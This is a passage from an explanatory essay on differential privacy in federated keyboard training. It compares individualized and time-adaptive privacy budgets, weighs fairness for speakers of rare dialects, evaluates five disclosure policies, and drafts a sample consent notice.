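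However, privacy loss depends on how often the firm uses the data, which an expiry date doesn't limit. Over a one-year consent period, a firm that trains quarterly reaches an ε of 9.8, and one that trains monthly reaches 18.0. An expiry date therefore needs a cap on privacy loss as well. A reasonable combination would be an annual cap, expiry after 12 months, and a renewal request that states the total loss so far. The firm would lose contributors who don't bother to renew, and they may type differently from those who do.

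### Budgets chosen by users

An operator could also let each person choose a budget. *Federated Learning With Individualized Privacy Through Client Sampling* (Lange, Borchardt and Rahm, 2025) describes a way to do this. Participants with the same budget form a group. The server adds the same amount of noise for everyone but selects people with larger budgets more often. It starts with the noise that the strictest group would need if everyone were selected equally often, then lowers the noise until the average selection rate reaches its target. At the end of training, every group has used exactly its own budget.

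Lange and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, with 420 rounds and about 30 participants in each. They assigned the privacy budgets themselves instead of having real users choose, and took the proportions of cautious and relaxed participants from earlier studies of privacy attitudes. The table shows accuracy when participants hold different mixes of images, as they would in practice.

| Strictest / middle / loosest budget | Handwritten digits (ε = 1, 2 or 3) | Small photographs (ε = 10, 20 or 30) |
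|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 90.7% | 16.8% |
| 54% / 37% / 9% | 93.5% | 25.4% |
| 34% / 43% / 23% | 94.6% | 26.5% |
| 0% / 0% / 100% | 95.1% | 30.1% |
| No privacy protection | 97.0% | 44.2% |

Giving users individual privacy budgets recovers much of the accuracy that a firm would lose by giving everyone the strictest budget. The photographs come in ten categories, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. Even the best private model for them is poor, and with budgets of 1, 2 and 3, the models did no better than guessing.

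Kiani, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Time-Adaptive Privacy Spending*, also vary the budget over time. A model learns coarse features first, and these survive more noise than the fine details it learns later. Their server therefore selects participants less often in the first half of training and saves part of their budgets for the second half. They simulated 100 participants with budgets of 10, 20 or 30 (10, 15 or 20 for the digits):

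| Method | Pictures of clothing | Handwritten digits | Predicting income |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 10 for everyone, even spending | 64.8% | 76.8% | 60.1% |
| Individual budgets, even spending | 65.5% | 76.9% | 70.9% |
| ε = 10 for everyone, saving early | 67.9% | 80.2% | 72.1% |
| Individual budgets, saving early | 70.6% | 83.8% | 77.5% |
| No privacy protection | 73.0% | 90.2% | 78.9% |

Spending less of the privacy budget in early rounds helps even when everyone has the same budget, so the operator can get part of the gain without asking users to choose. It also makes withdrawal more useful, because the loss per round never falls during training. Someone who leaves halfway through has therefore used at most half of their budget, measured in Rényi terms.

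Both methods need random selection, which Lange and colleagues acknowledge would be harder with unreliable devices.

#### Who shapes the model

People who accept more risk have more influence on the result. With budgets of 1, 2 and 3, Lange and colleagues' method selects each person in the loosest group roughly three times as often as each person in the strictest. If 54% of people choose the strictest budget and 9% choose the loosest, the 54% make only about 35% of the contributions, while the 9% make about 17%. Kiani and colleagues' method also clips cautious participants' updates to a shorter length.

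This wouldn't matter much if people's choice of privacy budget were unrelated to what they type. Kiani and colleagues assume no such link in one of their proofs, and say the assumption loses little generality because budgets reflect personal preferences while data reflects things like location. The assumption is doubtful for a keyboard. People who write about an illness or their immigration status have more reason to choose a strict budget, and the model would then learn less of the vocabulary they need.

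#### What the choice reveals

If a user's choice of privacy budget depends on their data, the choice also reveals something about that data. Suppose one person in ten has a certain illness, and 80% of those who have it choose the strictest budget, compared with 20% of everyone else. Someone who sees that Alice chose the strictest budget can raise their estimate that she is ill from 10% to 31%. Her choice reveals as much as an output with an ε of 1.4 could, but no privacy accountant includes it in her total.

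Kiani and colleagues warn that participants who set their own selection rates according to their updates could leak information, so they fix each person's schedule before training, using only the privacy budgets. This doesn't keep the budgets themselves private. An operator would have to keep people's budget choices secret, which is awkward when the server uses them to decide whom to select.

#### Who is responsible

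A company that offers a menu of budgets can also blame users for a weak guarantee. At ε = 30, one person's data can make an outcome about ten trillion times as likely, leaving δ aside. If a quarter of users pick that option because the company labels it "recommended", their consent is only nominal. Lange and colleagues say that individual budgets give people control and could encourage them to take part, but acknowledge that the added complexity means the risks must be explained clearly and fairly.

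A company should therefore offer only budgets it could defend as the setting for everyone. Cautious people can then ask for more protection, and no one is responsible for protecting themselves from a bad default.

### Five policies

A firm that runs training every month is a good test of any disclosure policy, because each run looks the same while the total privacy loss grows. Another test is a woman who types in a dialect that only a few thousand other people write.

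A user who types in an uncommon dialect has the same formal privacy guarantee as everyone else. Most people are better hidden than the guarantee requires because thousands of others type similar things. Her updates stand out, so her real risk is closer to the limit the guarantee allows. The noise added for privacy may also stop the model from learning her dialect. Dwork and colleagues note that differential privacy can hide important differences in small groups.

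If the model does learn the dialect, somebody could use it to recognise other speakers, including those who never took part, and the guarantee doesn't cover this. A rare word that ten speakers use is also harder to hide, like an address that several relatives type. The ten speakers' phones can have a joint ρ of 21.5 in one run, or an ε of about 66.

| Policy | The monthly firm | The dialect speaker |
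|---|---|---|
| No number | Can train as often as it likes unnoticed | Learns nothing |
| Public technical statement | Experts can work out the total if it gives the number of runs | Depends on an expert noticing her group |
| Short notice with a cap and a period | Has to add noise or train less often | Learns the general limit, but not that she stands out |
| Running total on the device | Users see the total rise every month | Sees the same figure as everyone else |
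| Regulator's ceiling | Has to change only if the ceiling covers the total | Has protection without reading anything, but may lose a useful keyboard |

#### Saying nothing, or telling the experts

The risk that epsilon will mislead people is a reason for companies to explain the number rather than withhold it. Some of the experts in Dibia and colleagues' study feared that people would compare epsilons and draw the wrong conclusions. But when no number is published, users can't check what a company does. The firm that trains monthly could start training every week, and its users would have no way to find out.

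Publishing a technical statement takes a firm little work, since it must already know its own settings, and disclosing them doesn't weaken the protection. Dwork and colleagues suggest that companies may hold back because they fear helping attackers or being sued if their practice departs from what they said. The registry OpenDP hosts would be an obvious place to publish the statement. The statement has to include the number of runs, the participation limit for each phone and the date of any reset, so that experts can work out the total privacy loss.

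*Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* proposes an indicator of how disclosure risk varies among the people in a dataset, meant to help whoever chooses ε. This is useful for the dialect speaker because the firm could check whether speakers of rare dialects need more noise. Like a personal privacy total, the result could be risky to publish.

#### Telling users

A short notice that caps the privacy loss over a stated period would limit how the firm that trains monthly can operate. If the firm promised to stay within ρ = 0.86 a year, it could no longer train 12 times at ρ = 0.215 per run. It could keep training monthly with about 1.7 times as much noise in each run, or train once a quarter with the current amount.

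The notice could tell the dialect speaker that unusual typing is easier to detect. This would be honest, but it might discourage some people from taking part. In Dibia and colleagues' study, one expert discussed a label that tells people how large a group must be for accurate results, and warned that someone from a very small group might see no point in participating. If enough dialect speakers leave, the keyboard will get worse for those who remain.

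A running total on the phone shows most directly how the privacy loss grows. In Google's earlier system, a phone could count the runs it had joined. In the newest one, the phone has no record of how often a program uses its upload, but it could add up the maximum loss that each public policy allows. The total would only rise, and the owner could do nothing about it except leave. Even researchers find privacy budgets confusing, so many owners might misread the total or ignore it. It would fit better on a details page for people who want to follow it than on a screen that everyone sees.

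#### Setting a ceiling

A regulator's ceiling on ε would protect even users who read nothing about their privacy. Dwork and colleagues argue that society can apply its own judgement in choosing ε, and that a regulator could make this choice instead of the company. They would accept weaker protection for a valuable purpose such as curing cancer, or where contracts and laws also restrict how the data is used. A single ceiling would ignore these differences. Experts also disagree about what values of ε are normal, so setting a ceiling for keyboards would be a political decision about acceptable risk rather than a scientific one.

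A limit would also have to cover each person's total privacy loss over a year. The firm that trains monthly could comply with a limit of ε = 5 per run indefinitely, but a yearly ceiling would force it to change. That ceiling would need to fix δ and specify how to count people with several devices.

The dialect speaker might regret a strict ceiling. A separate model for her dialect, like Google's model for Portugal, would have few phones to learn from, so each would have to take part in training more often. The noise needed to meet the ceiling could make the model useless. Dwork and colleagues say that differential privacy is the wrong tool for small datasets, and that legal limits on access sometimes work better. A regulator could let such a model exceed the ceiling if it is trained on data from volunteers who know the risk and few people have access to it.

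None of this would stop a company from treating dialect speakers differently once it could recognise them. Dwork and Mulligan (2013) argued that more transparency and better privacy controls do not address unfair classification in online profiling. Preventing unfair treatment takes rules about how companies may use a model.

For most keyboards, the best policy is a short notice with a cap, together with a technical statement that lets experts check it. Both are needed because the notice only works if people read it, and the technical statement is not written for the users who have to decide whether to consent. A ceiling on total privacy loss would also be useful if a regulator can justify the number.

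### A sample notice

Suppose the monthly firm adds enough noise to keep each phone's ρ at or below 0.86 a year. Its notice could read:

> **Help improve typing suggestions?**
>
> If you agree, we will use what you type on this phone to train our keyboard about once a month for 12 months. We add random noise to make it harder to tell whether we used your phone.
>
> The noise can't hide everything. Imagine an expert who knows everyone else's data, studies a full year of results and guesses whether we used your phone. The expert would be right up to 74 times out of 100. A coin flip would be right 50 times. If you agree again every year, this could rise to 93 times out of 100 after five years.
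>
> After 12 months we will stop unless you agree again. You can also stop at any time in Settings. We will then no longer use your typing, but we can't take back what earlier results may have revealed.
>
> This limit applies to each of your devices separately. *Technical details*

The firm has an obvious reason to drop the five-year figure, because the figure makes the offer less attractive. Without it, a reader could easily think the risk starts again from zero each year. Nobody has tested this wording, and a fair test would compare versions with and without the five-year figure.

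The notice gives only the expert's average success rate and omits the very rare cases in which the expert could become almost certain. It also gives no figure for people with more than one device. For someone with two devices, the expert could in the worst case be right about 90 times out of 100 after one year.

The technical page would have to explain δ, the type of noise and whom users have to trust. It should also state whether the limit covers trial runs and the company's other products, such as speech recognition. The notice is also accurate only if the software works as intended.

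It doesn't warn the dialect speaker that she is easier to detect, or say what the model could reveal about people who write as she does. It also asks only the phone's owner for consent. Alice's messages contain her friends' names, addresses and illnesses. In contextual integrity terms, her friends are the subjects of this information and Alice is its sender, so she can't consent on their behalf.
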